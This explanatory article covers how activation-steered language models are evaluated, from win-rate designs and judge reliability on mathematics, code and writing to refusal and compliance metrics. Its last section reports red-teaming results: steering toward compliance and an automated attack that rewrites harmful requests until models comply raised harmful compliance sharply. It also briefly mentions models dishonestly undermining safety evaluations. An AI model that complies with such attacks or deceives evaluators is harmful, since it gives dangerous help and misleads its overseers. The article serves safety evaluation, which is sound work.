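# Head-to-head evaluation of steered language models: win rates across task categories and the trouble with win-minus-loss differences

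## Steered models and head-to-head comparison

Head-to-head evaluation compares two language models' answers to the same prompts by asking a judge which answer is better. The judge is usually another language model and sometimes a person. Researchers use this test to study the effects of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally as it runs, without changing its trained weights. The result is normally a percentage called the win rate. Papers use that term for several different measurements, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows which model was the opponent and what question the judge answered.

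### How activation steering works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token. This list is the hidden state, h. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, it has 1,600 entries. Steering adds a second list of the same length, the direction v, after multiplying it by a number α:

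h' = h + αv

If the hidden state had two entries instead of 1,600, with h = (1.0, −0.5), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2, adding αv to h would give (1.0 + 1.2, −0.5 + 1.6), or (2.2, 1.1). Every later layer would work from this new hidden state. When the steering strength α is zero, the hidden state doesn't change, and when α is negative, it moves in the opposite direction.

The steering direction comes from contrasting examples. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model separately on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states. Given the opening "I hate you because", the model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without steering, and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with the direction added.

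A single pair of words is a thin basis for a direction, and a common recipe averages over many pairs. If h⁺ is the hidden state for an example that shows the trait and h⁻ the hidden state for its partner that does not, then over N pairs

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that this average brings the negative examples closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than any other fixed direction. This result concerns hidden states and doesn't guarantee that the model will write good text. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, applied the recipe to 100 pairs per concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They scaled each direction to length 1 so that α alone set the steering strength.

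Some steering methods rescale the hidden state instead of adding to it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built two methods that act only on tokens whose hidden states fall on the wrong side of a boundary.

Steering strength has no common unit, so a larger α in one paper doesn't necessarily mean a stronger push than a smaller α in another. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, used directions of length 1 and set α to 26 on one model and 20 on another, because those values made the added vector about 15 percent as long as the hidden state. Herbster and colleagues scaled their direction so that α = 1 equals the average gap between honest and dishonest examples, and their plain additive method worked best at α = 4.

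The natural comparison for a steered model is the same model without the intervention, called the base model. "Base model" also commonly means a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions, but in a steering test the base model is very often a chat model, which has had plenty of that training.

### Two things to find out

Someone who steers a model toward cheerfulness needs to know whether its answers became more cheerful and whether it can still explain a tax form. In 2023, Turner and colleagues asked both whether steering shifted the model's behaviour and whether the model kept its general abilities.

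Stronger steering tends to bring out more of the trait but make the answers worse. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that a larger steering factor lowered the instruction-following score for every method whose strength they varied. Zeng and colleagues deliberately tested strengths reaching just past the point where the text became incoherent. An evaluator who measured only the trait could easily choose a strength that ruins the answers, and one who measured only quality would often conclude that the best strength is zero.

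Checking that the text still reads well does not answer the second question either. When Herbster and colleagues added a uniform push toward honesty, a judge model gave the answers 89 out of 100 for coherence, not far below the 95 it gave the unsteered model under an honest system prompt. Yet the same intervention lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by about 13 points.

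Besides damaging a model's abilities, steering can change the content of its answers in unintended ways. For example, a model steered to talk about social justice may also talk more about economics. Pan and colleagues call this spillover and measure it by asking the judge about every value in their set, including the ones they were not steering.

Researchers disagree about whether to combine steering success and text quality into one score. Wu and colleagues had a judge rate each response 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and then took the harmonic mean, an average that a single low rating pulls down sharply. This prevents a method from scoring high with gibberish about the right topic, but the combined score doesn't show which of the three ratings changed. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports instruction-following accuracy and coherence in separate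 columns, so readers can see that adding steering to a prompt raised accuracy throughout but made some of the models less coherent.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user asks why their tomato plants' leaves are curling. The base model answers, "Heat or uneven watering is the usual cause. Water deeply twice a week and shade the plants in the afternoon." The model steered toward cheerfulness answers, "Good news, your tomatoes will probably be fine! Curling is very common in hot weather." A judge reads the prompt and both answers, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks one or declares a tie.

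The evaluator records a win if the judge picked the steered model's answer, a loss if the judge picked the base model's answer, and a tie if the judge picked neither. Over a set of prompts, the shares of wins, ties and losses are w, t and l, which sum to 1.

The verdict on the tomato question depends on what the evaluator asked the judge. A judge looking for the more cheerful answer would record a win, but one looking for the more useful answer would probably record a loss, since the steered answer never mentions water or shade. Published tests differ in the same way. Pan and colleagues asked which response placed more emphasis on a named value. Zeng and colleagues asked which output showed more of one pole of a concept, happy or sad, and chose the pole at random, so the correct pick was the unsteered output on about half the prompts. They also shuffled the order of the two outputs, because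 judges can favour an answer for its position alone, and counted a tie as a failure to steer, which makes their figure strict. In one of their checks, Herbster and colleagues asked which response was better on trait and coherence together, so a win could reflect either.

### From judge models to steered models

The use of judge models to compare language models spread in 2023, largely through two test sets. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and Herbster and colleagues use it with a judge that scores the replies from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one.

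Steering research did not adopt head-to-head comparison immediately. Turner and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text, used automatic classifiers for sentiment and toxicity, and asked GPT-3.5 whether a completion was on topic. Two years later, Wu and colleagues used AlpacaEval's instructions but had their judge rate each answer separately. In 2026, Herbster and colleagues used AlpacaEval to compare a steered model with its own base model, while Pan and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues wrote comparison questions about the trait they were steering.

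### Three designs with one name

The most direct design compares the steered model with its base model. Herbster and colleagues report an AlpacaEval win rate against the same model with steering switched off, and they read anything below 50 percent as harm to the quality of open-ended answers. Apart from the randomness of sampling, the two sides differ only in the intervention, so the verdicts bear on what most readers want to know, which is whether steering makes the answers better or worse.

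Another design compares the steered model and the base model separately with a fixed third model, as AlpacaEval does in its standard form. Each gets its own win rate, and the evaluator compares the two percentages. This is convenient for ranking dozens of models, but it can miss the effect of steering entirely. If the third model is so much stronger that it wins every contest, both models score 0 percent, even if the steered answer is slightly better than the base answer on every prompt and would win 100 percent of direct comparisons. Converting the two rates into a direct win rate requires an extra assumption about how preferences across different pairs of models are related.

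The remaining design compares one steering method with another and leaves out the base model. Wu and colleagues publish a "winrate" of this kind against sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break hidden states down into a large number of candidate directions. They compared the methods' combined 0-to-2 scores concept by concept, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss, so no judge saw two answers side by side. The simple difference-of-averages method won roughly 60 percent of the time with a mean score of only 0.239 out of 2, because its opponent was weak. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also derives its wins, ties and losses against rival methods from scores, in this case given by human raters. Such figures help someone choose between methods but don't show whether any of them improves on not steering at all.

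### Comparison against scores and ratings

Some tasks, such as MMLU, do not need a judge because a script can check answers against a key and count how many are correct before and after steering. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence or a short story, have no such key, so the evaluator must ask a judge either to score each output or to choose between two outputs.

To score outputs reliably, a judge must mean the same thing by a 6 each time. In *MetaSteer* (2026), three judge models scored the same steered outputs, and some gave modestly higher scores than others, but they largely agreed on which methods were better. Head-to-head comparison uses only the ordering, where agreement is strongest. But the same finding shows that scores can also recover an ordering if an evaluator averages enough of them.

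Pan and colleagues make the clearest case for head-to-head comparison. They first had answers marked from 0 to 10 for how much they emphasised a value, and steering strength explained less than 3 percent of the variation in those marks. Side-by-side judging of the same data produced win rates of 55 to 65 percent. The two figures measure different things and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a judge can detect a shift in emphasis between two texts that it would give the same mark. However, 49.5 percent of the votes in their main experiment were ties. They take this as support for the pairwise method, but a plainer explanation is that three quarters of those votes concerned values that the steering was supposed to leave alone, where a tie is the right answer.

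Herbster and colleagues ranked steering strengths through a tournament of pairwise comparisons, and the ranking closely matched the one from their 0-to-100 scores. Their steering had raised honesty scores from 24 to between 62 and 77, a change large enough to show on any reasonable scale. The same judge model produced both rankings, so their agreement cannot rule out a shared bias. Together with the findings of Pan and colleagues, this suggests that pairwise comparison is most useful when the effect is small.

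Pan and colleagues note that pairwise judging is more easily swayed by style than marking each answer on its own. It is also purely relative, so an answer can win without being good.

Most importantly, a win rate leaves out how much better one answer is than the other. Suppose a careful reader would give the base model 7 out of 10 on each of ten prompts, and the steered model 8 on six of them and 2 on the other four. The steered model wins six comparisons and loses four, for a win rate of 60 percent, but its average mark is 5.6, compared with 7 for the base model. Steering is prone to this pattern if it slightly improves most answers but ruins a few, and the win rate alone would not show the drop in average quality.

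An evaluator can also ask the judge for the margin of each win. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which is about training models to write fiction rather than steering them, describes a prompt in which the judge compares two stories on eight criteria and marks the winner of each criterion with one to five plus signs. The story with more plus signs in total wins the comparison. The win rate counts only which story won, so a lead of one plus sign counts as much as a lead of thirty.

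## Choosing prompts and generating paired answers

Evaluators usually test a steered model on several kinds of prompt, because steering can damage one ability without affecting another. A script can check most answers to mathematics, coding and commonsense prompts, while scores for writing depend much more on the judge. Red-teaming prompts, which ask for harmful help, need different judging criteria because a refusal may be the better answer.

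### Mathematics

For a mathematics problem, the better answer is the correct one, and a script can check correctness by comparing the model's final answer with a key. The script must recognise that "35" and "the answer is 35" are the same. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam problems, gave a judge model the correct answer and asked only whether the response matched it. On about 70,000 responses that fixed rules could also grade, the judge's grades matched the rules' grades 99.31 percent of the time. The judge could also grade the quarter of responses from which the rules failed to extract an answer.

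The answer key has to be right, however. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that judges who received deliberately false solutions to physics questions gave some correct student answers almost no marks.

In a head-to-head comparison, the judge normally has no answer key. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models such a judge as solving the problem itself and checking whether its answer matches the one it is judging. Suppose the judge solves 70 percent of four-option questions and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. It would then accept a correct answer 70 percent of the time and a given wrong answer 10 percent of the time. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those in the answers it reads, which is doubtful. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, cite earlier evidence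 that a judge reading a wrong answer tends to make the same mistake.

The best judges now do well on this kind of task, but judges vary widely. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers to knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. GPT-4.1 mini picked the better answer in 64.0 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both reached 93.1 percent. JEV, a cheap judge that returns a verdict without written reasoning, came within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality but trailed it by 14.3 points on mathematics, so an evaluator who checked JEV only on chat prompts would badly overestimate how well it judges mathematics.

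Presentation also affects a judge's accuracy. When the worse answer was written more elaborately, JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4 to 76.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra's from 91.8 to 90.1 percent. Steering often changes style, so a weak judge could easily mistake a change in style for a change in mathematical ability.

Judges also do better on some kinds of text than on others. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), leading judges had a failure rate of 12.8 percent on solutions written by language models and 28.7 percent on solutions by high-school students. Steered answers are still model-written, but strong steering can make them unlike ordinary model output, so the judge is worth checking on a sample of them.

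A judge is useful for assessing qualities that an answer key can't. *Cliff* (2026) notes that an automatic check may pass a solution that reached the right answer by guesswork or flawed reasoning. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) uses a judge to rank correct solutions by their logic, notation and efficiency.

### Coding

The better program does what the user asked for. Unit tests check this by running the program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Tests can miss errors, though: *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports a few programs that passed their tests even though an LLM judge had correctly marked them as wrong.

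A judge that only reads a program can miss errors that running it would reveal. *DevBench* (2026) compared a judge's scores with human scores on 450 pieces of code. The scores differed by more than two points on 50 pieces, and the judge's score was too high on 31 of those. In 19 of the 31, the code was tidy and plausible but contained a subtle logical error, such as stopping a loop one step early. In the other 12, the model had added code that nobody requested, and the judge rewarded it as helpful.

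Jiang and colleagues paired programs for competition problems so that one program passed every test and the other failed at least one. The best of 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the working program in 82 percent of pairs and in 62 percent of hard pairs. The second figure is lower partly because they defined hard pairs by how many strong judges got them wrong. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points.

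Those are 2025 models, and newer judges are stronger, but reading code remains harder than reading prose. Li and colleagues found that JEV and GPT-6 Astra were both nearly perfect when a bug was visible in the text. When the judge had to trace what the program would do, JEV fell 21.4 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one set of problems. *JURIST* (2026) trained a judge to choose among several programs for the same problem. Its choices were correct 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent for a random choice and 87.0 percent for a perfect one. The trained judge therefore achieved most of the improvement over random choice that tests would have given.

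When both programs pass, the tests have nothing more to offer, and the evaluator can ask a judge which one is easier to read.

### Commonsense

Commonsense prompts are questions about everyday situations. In HellaSwag, for example, the model picks which of several endings sensibly continues a scene. The questions are usually multiple-choice, so the better answer is the one that matches the answer key. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses HellaSwag, ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems) to measure how steering toward truthfulness damages unrelated abilities. One of its analyses averages the three scores, which is convenient but hides whether commonsense or arithmetic suffered.

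The main difficulty is that a steered model may give the right answer in a form the script doesn't recognise. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends unrecognised responses to a judge, excludes any that remain unclear, and reports how many it excluded. Other tests count all unrecognised responses as wrong. If a model gives 80 correct answers, 10 incorrect and 10 unreadable, it scores 88.9 percent when the unreadable ones are excluded and 80 percent when they count as wrong. For a steered model, counting them as wrong is usually safer, because the steering may have made them unreadable.

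*SLMJury* (2026) found that small judge models sometimes rejected correct answers to commonsense questions because they misread how the answer depended on context. Free-form questions add another problem because the answer key rarely lists every acceptable answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that relied only on reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. If steering makes a model phrase correct answers unusually, such a judge could reject them, making the model appear to have lost knowledge.

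### Writing

For writing tasks, "better" can mean clearer, more original or closer to the request, so the evaluator has to tell the judge which of these to look for. Scripts can catch some failures, such as heavy repetition, but the judge has to do most of the evaluation.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered models as they summarised chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers. At high strengths, the models first invented facts that suited the steering direction and later began repeating words. Steering for sentiment produced more invented facts than steering for readability. A summary with an invented cheerful detail may still read well, so a judge that sees only the two summaries is unlikely to notice the invention.

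Giving the judge the source article should help, though not enough to make it reliable. Li and colleagues tested three judges on detecting unsupported claims. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels about 69 to 70 percent of the time on summaries, where the original document was available, but only 53.5 to 56 percent of the time on general answers with no reference. That is close to guessing, yet the judges' average reported confidence on those answers was above 90 percent. The two sets contained different material, so the document may not account for the whole gap.

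### When the verdicts and the accuracy disagree

Suppose a base model and a steered model solve the same 180 of 200 mathematics problems, but the steered model explains its steps more pleasantly. The judge prefers the steered model's answer on 100 problems, prefers the base model's on 40, and declares 60 ties. Wins exceed losses by 60 problems, or 30 percentage points, even though both models score 90 percent. The judge may be right that the explanations are nicer, but it would be wrong to report the 30 points as a gain in mathematics.

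The win-minus-loss difference can also hide a drop in accuracy. Suppose the base model again solves 180 of the 200 problems, but steering breaks 12 of those and fixes 2 others. The steered model then solves 170, so accuracy falls by 5 percentage points. The judge detects half of these 14 changes, recording 6 losses, 1 win and 7 ties. On the other 186 problems, where both answers are right or both are wrong, it records 22 wins and 18 losses for style, and 146 ties. The totals are 23 wins, 24 losses and 153 ties. The win-minus-loss difference is only half a percentage point against the steered model, so most readers would conclude that steering did no harm.

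When Jiang and colleagues had judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, roughly half of the pairs received equal scores, even though one program in each pair passed its tests and the other failed. Their side-by-side prompt did not allow ties, so those comparisons can't show how often judges would have declared one.

An evaluator can avoid both errors by checking correctness with the answer key or the tests and using the judge only on pairs where both answers are correct.

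### Measuring a small loss directly

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered Qwen3 reasoning models to spend less time rechecking their work and measured the effect on accuracy without a judge. In the main tests, each model answered every question four times. If sᵢ is the share of the steered model's answers to question i that were correct, and bᵢ is the same share for the base model, then the accuracy change over n questions is

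Δ = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − bᵢ)

If the base model got a question right four times out of four and the steered model three times out of four, that question contributes −0.25. The formula compares the two models on the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions do not add noise to the result. Vitenko calculated most of the 95 percent intervals by repeatedly drawing new sets of questions from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the change each time.

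The paper also covers models that Vitenko trained on steered output and then ran without steering. Those results show what a model can learn from steered text, rather than how steering affects a model while it is applied.

| Model compared with its base | Questions | Accuracy change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model, steered | GSM8K, 1,319 | −0.82 | −1.42 to −0.21 |
| 1.7B model, steered | MATH-500, 500 | −3.05 | −4.40 to −1.70 |
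| 8B model, steered | MATH, 1,000 mixed | −0.02 | −0.50 to +0.45 |
| 8B model trained on steered output, steering off | MATH, 1,000 mixed | −0.85 | −1.35 to −0.35 |
| 8B model, steered | MATH, 400 hard | −0.31 | −1.31 to +0.69 |
| 8B model trained on steered output, steering off | MATH, 400 hard | −1.44 | −2.44 to −0.44 |

On the same 1,000 questions, the steered 8B model shows no clear loss, but the model trained on its output does. The two models ran in different software, each with its own base run, so the gap between their results is only approximate. The −0.85 figure is the trained model's result and does not measure the effect of steering itself.

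The 0.82-point loss on GSM8K is about 11 of 1,319 questions. A judge would need to make very few mistakes to detect an effect that small. Steering had a much larger benefit, shortening answers by 45.8 percent.

The choice of questions strongly affects the size of the loss. On MATH-500, accuracy changed by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points from difficulty level 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest), so a test of only easy problems would have shown almost no loss. One of Vitenko's GSM8K sets contains only questions that the base model had answered correctly in four earlier attempts. Base accuracy on this set was 98.92 percent, which left the steered model almost no room to improve, so the set is much better for detecting harm than gains.

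Vitenko used a judge to decide whether correct solutions would make good worked examples for a student, which the answer key could not measure. The judge evaluated 200 pairs in which both models had reached the correct answer, reading one solution at a time. It accepted 85.0 percent of the base model's solutions and 83.5 percent of the steered model's, a difference well within the margin of error.

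### Generating the two answers

Both models should receive the same prompt, including any system prompt, and use the same decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token. Greedy decoding, used in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026), always picks the most probable token. This gives nearly the same answer every time, so one run per model is enough, but it shows only one of the many answers the model might give in ordinary use. Sampling picks tokens partly at random, which shows more of that variety but adds noise, so Vitenko collected several answers to each question.

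Evaluators also limit the length of the answers. Hsu and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens. Braun and colleagues allowed 50 for summaries of chats, 150 for news and 300 for scientific papers, while Vitenko's main tests allowed 16,384 or 32,768. The same limit can affect the two models differently, because steering often changes how much a model writes. When Vitenko reversed the steering direction at full strength, so that the model rechecked its work more, 55 percent of answers reached the limit, compared with under 1 percent for the base model. Vitenko counted those answers as wrong. A judge will probably also mark down an answer that stops mid-sentence, so the evaluator should report how many of each model's answers the limit cut off. Raising the limit has side effects too, since judges can favour longer answers.

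For models that reason before answering, the evaluator must also decide whether to show the judge the reasoning. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* removes it so that a long chain of thought does not overwhelm a short answer. This matters especially when steering is meant to change how long the model reasons.

### Keeping tuning prompts apart from test prompts

An evaluator who tries many steering settings and reports the best result on the same prompts will tend to exaggerate the benefit, because the best result is probably partly luck. In Vitenko's tuning on 200 development questions, for example, full-strength steering changed accuracy by −4.0, +2.5, −1.0 or +1.5 points, depending on where in the answer it began. All four intervals included zero, so reporting only the best result would have turned noise-level evidence into a claimed gain of 2.5 points. Vitenko instead narrowed the choice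 on a larger development set, settled on the same setting, and kept it fixed for the tests, where accuracy fell by 0.82 points on GSM8K and 3.05 on MATH-500. The development questions were harder on average, so luck may not explain the whole difference.

The test should also exclude the examples used to build the steering direction. Hsu and colleagues used 50 test prompts per task that they had not used to build the direction or choose the steering strength. Braun and colleagues drew 250 articles that they had not used to build their directions. Vitenko built the direction from a model's solution to a single competition problem and left that problem out of the competition test.

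Vitenko's full GSM8K test includes 86 questions from the development set used to choose the steering strength. The 997-question subset excludes these questions and shows almost the same loss, 0.78 points, so the overlap probably made little difference.

### Two controls

Before comparing a steered model with its base, an evaluator can compare the base model with itself. The model answers every prompt twice with different random seeds, and the judge compares the two sets as if one came from a steered model. Wins and losses should roughly balance. A clear imbalance suggests that something in the procedure favours one side, such as the order in which the judge sees the answers. A small imbalance shows how large a difference can arise by chance. The model needs to sample its answers, because greedy decoding would make the two sets nearly identical.

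Vitenko ran the base 1.7B model twice on the same 400 questions, and it scored 91.4 percent in one run and 90.2 percent in the other. That 1.2-point gap is larger than several of the steering effects in the table above. Steering appeared to lower the score by 3.12 points from the 91.4 percent base and by 2.1 points from the 90.2 percent base. The steered model therefore scored about 88.3 and 88.1 percent, so most of the disagreement between the two estimates came from the base model.

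The other control replaces the steering direction with a random one. The evaluator draws a random vector, scales it to the same magnitude as the steering vector, and adds it in the same places. If the random direction has the same effect as the real one, the effect comes from disturbing the model and is not evidence of what the direction means.

One of Vitenko's smaller experiments shows why this is necessary. When applied before ordinary paragraphs, a steering edit meant to reduce doubt lowered the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8 to 6.5 percent. A random vector had the same effect, so this result is no evidence that the edit worked as intended. When the model was about to write "Wait", the edit lowered the share from 96.5 to 74.2 percent, while the random vector lowered it only to 94.1 percent, so the direction of the edit clearly mattered there.

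In the full MATH-500 test, three random directions changed accuracy by between 0.00 and +0.35 points, compared with −3.05 for the real direction. The accuracy loss therefore came from the particular direction, not just from adding a large vector. Using several random directions is sensible because their effects can differ a good deal. On the 997 easier GSM8K questions, one left the average answer length unchanged and another increased it by 18.9 percent.

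A random direction is a fair control only if its strength is fixed in the same way. Hsu and colleagues trained their method to adjust the strength to the text at each point. On several tasks, the method could then steer the model even along a random direction, though generally less well than along a real one. The trained strength carried information about the task, so the random direction was no longer a neutral disturbance.

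## Comparing answers to harmful requests

Unlike a mathematics problem, a request for help with a crime has no answer that every careful judge would prefer. One judge may prefer the model that refuses, and another the model that does what the user asked. On red-teaming prompts, "better" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator tells the judge whether to look for safety or helpfulness.

### Four possible outcomes

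If each model either refuses or complies, there are four possible pairs of answers. The table gives the judge's verdict on the steered model for each pair under three different instructions.

| Base model | Steered model | "Pick the safer answer" | "Pick the more helpful answer" | "Pick the better answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Tie | Tie | May depend on tone |
| Refuses | Complies | Loss | Win | Depends on the judge |
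| Complies | Refuses | Win | Loss | Depends on the judge |
| Complies | Complies | Tie, unless one answer is less dangerous | Tie, unless one answer is fuller | May depend on detail and style |

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to a base model and a steered model. Both models refuse 70, only the base model refuses 20, only the steered model refuses 4, and both comply with 6. If matching outcomes count as ties, a judge looking for safety records 4 wins and 20 losses for the steered model, a win-minus-loss difference of −16 percentage points. A judge looking for helpfulness records 20 wins and 4 losses on the same answers, a difference of +16 points.

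The reversal holds for any numbers. If a is the share of prompts that only the base model refuses, and b the share that only the steered model refuses, then

d(safety) = b − a

d(helpfulness) = a − b

In the example, the base model complied with 10 harmful requests and the steered model with 26, so the 16-point difference equals the rise in harmful compliance. With the safety instruction, the win-minus-loss difference therefore measures the change correctly, provided that the judge declares a tie whenever both models refuse or both comply. It doesn't measure the level of compliance, because a rise from 10 to 26 percent and a rise from 74 to 90 percent both produce −16.

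Real answers also don't always fit the table's categories. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals, adds partial compliance as a category between full compliance and noncompliance. Its judge assigns categories based on whether the response does the task the user requested, not on how helpful it is in general. With three categories for each model's answer, a pair of answers has nine possible combinations, and the evaluator has to decide whether a partial answer beats a refusal.

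### When both models refuse

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) includes two answers to a request for help with counterfeiting money. Both versions of the model apologised and declined. The unsteered model then suggested legal ways to earn money, while the model steered toward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, added that counterfeiting undermines the financial system. A judge asked only which answer is better would probably decide by comparing the suggestion with the lecture. The resulting preference may be reasonable, but neither answer is safer than the other.

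Enough preferences for one model's wording of refusals could produce a large net win with no change in safety. Suppose both models refuse all 100 requests, and the judge prefers the steered model's wording on 55, prefers the base model's on 15 and declares 30 ties. The net difference is +40 points, although neither model complied with a harmful request.

A steered model could become less safe and still win more comparisons than it loses if the judge rewards polite refusals. Suppose the base model refuses all 100 harmful requests and the steered model refuses 90. The judge correctly records 10 losses for the steered model's harmful answers. On the 90 requests that both models refuse, it picks the steered model's refusal for its tone on 30, picks the base model's on 10, and declares 50 ties. The steered model then has 30 wins and 20 losses, a net difference of +10, even though it now helps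 with one harmful request in ten. Instructing the judge to call two refusals a tie would prevent this, if the judge follows the instruction.

### Measuring compliance and refusal separately

An evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring each model's answers on their own, using two sets of prompts:

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests the model helped with ÷ all harmful requests

over-refusal rate = harmless requests the model refused ÷ all harmless requests

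Papers often call the harmful compliance rate the attack success rate, and the over-refusal rate the false refusal rate. Both are necessary, because a model that refuses every request has a perfect harmful compliance rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100 percent.

The harmless set should include requests that look harmful, since models rarely refuse plainly harmless ones, such as explaining why water is important. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, gives the example of a user asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of such requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of more than 7.1 million prompt-response pairs, used both collections, with two judge models from different developers to reduce the influence of quirks in one model family's safety training.

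Each rate also needs its own scorer, because harmful compliance is more than the absence of refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as compliance if it gives the dangerous details, even after a disclaimer or in a fictional story. An answer that stays on topic but leaves out the usable details counts as a refusal.

Other evaluators make that last distinction differently. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that a standard refusal judge wrongly flagged refusals followed by general information about the topic, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to stop counting such answers as refusals. The same response could therefore raise the refusal rate in one paper and lower it in another, so refusal rates from different papers are hard to compare.

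Refusals seem to be easier to recognise than harmful help. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) used one scorer for refusal and another for compliance, and compared each with three other judges. The other judges agreed with the refusal scorer on 94.3 to 95.0 percent of 3,498 responses to harmless requests, but with the compliance scorer on only 84.8 to 91.2 percent of 467 responses to harmful ones. The prompts differed, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable. The disagreements had little effect on the main result, since the tested method's compliance rate stayed between 1.96 and 2.82 percent under every judge.

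A scorer that is accurate on average can still fail on unusual text. For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters labelled a sample of 300 answers separately for compliance, refusal and coherence, without knowing which model or condition had produced them. The main judge agreed with the human consensus on compliance in 94.8 percent of the 97 answers for which its individual verdicts were available. But on one control that used a random steering direction, the judge counted 32.3 percent of answers as harmful compliance, far more than the human raters did. If the evaluators had trusted the judge there, they would have underestimated how much the real direction added.

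### Incoherent answers

Strong steering can produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help. The evaluator should label gibberish separately, because how it is counted can reverse the result.

Suppose the base model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 80, while the steered model complies with 15, refuses 45 and writes gibberish for 40. Harmful compliance falls from 20 to 15 percent of all requests, but rises to 25 percent if we count only the 60 readable answers. The 15 percent measures how much harmful text the steered model produced, and the 25 percent measures how often it complied when its answer was readable. Interpreting either figure requires knowing that 40 percent of the answers were gibberish.

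Published work uses both denominators. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* keeps ambiguous answers in the denominator, while Li, Fastowski and colleagues leave incomprehensible ones out. This made little difference to their results, because fewer than 5 percent of answers were incomprehensible in almost all of their runs. The choice can matter a lot in other studies. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tried each steering direction at many strengths and counted a change between refusal and compliance only if the answer was still readable. With one direction, they lost 40.9 percent of prompts to degenerate text.

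### Higher win rates alongside weaker refusals

A head-to-head test on ordinary prompts cannot detect a loss of safety, because it contains nothing the model should refuse. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) show how much results on ordinary prompts can differ from results on harmful requests. They steered three chat models toward compliance, as a developer might to stop a model from refusing harmless questions. They derived the steering direction from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer.

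They then measured a win rate on 100 questions from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They sent the harmful requests both directly and through an automated attack that rewrites each request until the model complies. Each table cell shows the rate before and after steering.

| Model | Win rate, as published | Harmless prompts refused | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Harmful requests that succeeded under attack |
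|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.31 → 4.67 | 9% → 6% | 0% → 16% | 77% → 94.25% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.51 → 2.79 | 2% → 0% | 2% → 38.5% | 71% → 81.25% |
| Gemma-7B | 2.38 → 3.88 | 18% → 1% | 3.25% → 25.5% | 71% → 93.5% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude from the win rates that steering improved the answers' overall quality. The figures are weak evidence for that. The steered model and its base model were each compared with GPT-4, not with each other. The paper calls GPT-4 the "reference model (judge)", so it isn't clear whether GPT-4 wrote the opposing answers, judged the comparisons or did both.

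The paper gives no units either. The figures are probably percentages, and if so, every model lost at least 95 percent of its contests with and without steering. A plain count of wins on 100 questions could not produce 0.31 percent, so the score must be adjusted in some way. The paper calls it "length invariant", which suggests a correction for answer length. If the figures are percentages, Llama-2-7B's rise from 0.31 to 4.67 equals about four more wins per 100 questions, and Llama-3-8B's gain equals less than a third of one win. Llama-2-7B's improvement appears fifteenfold mostly because its starting figure is so small.

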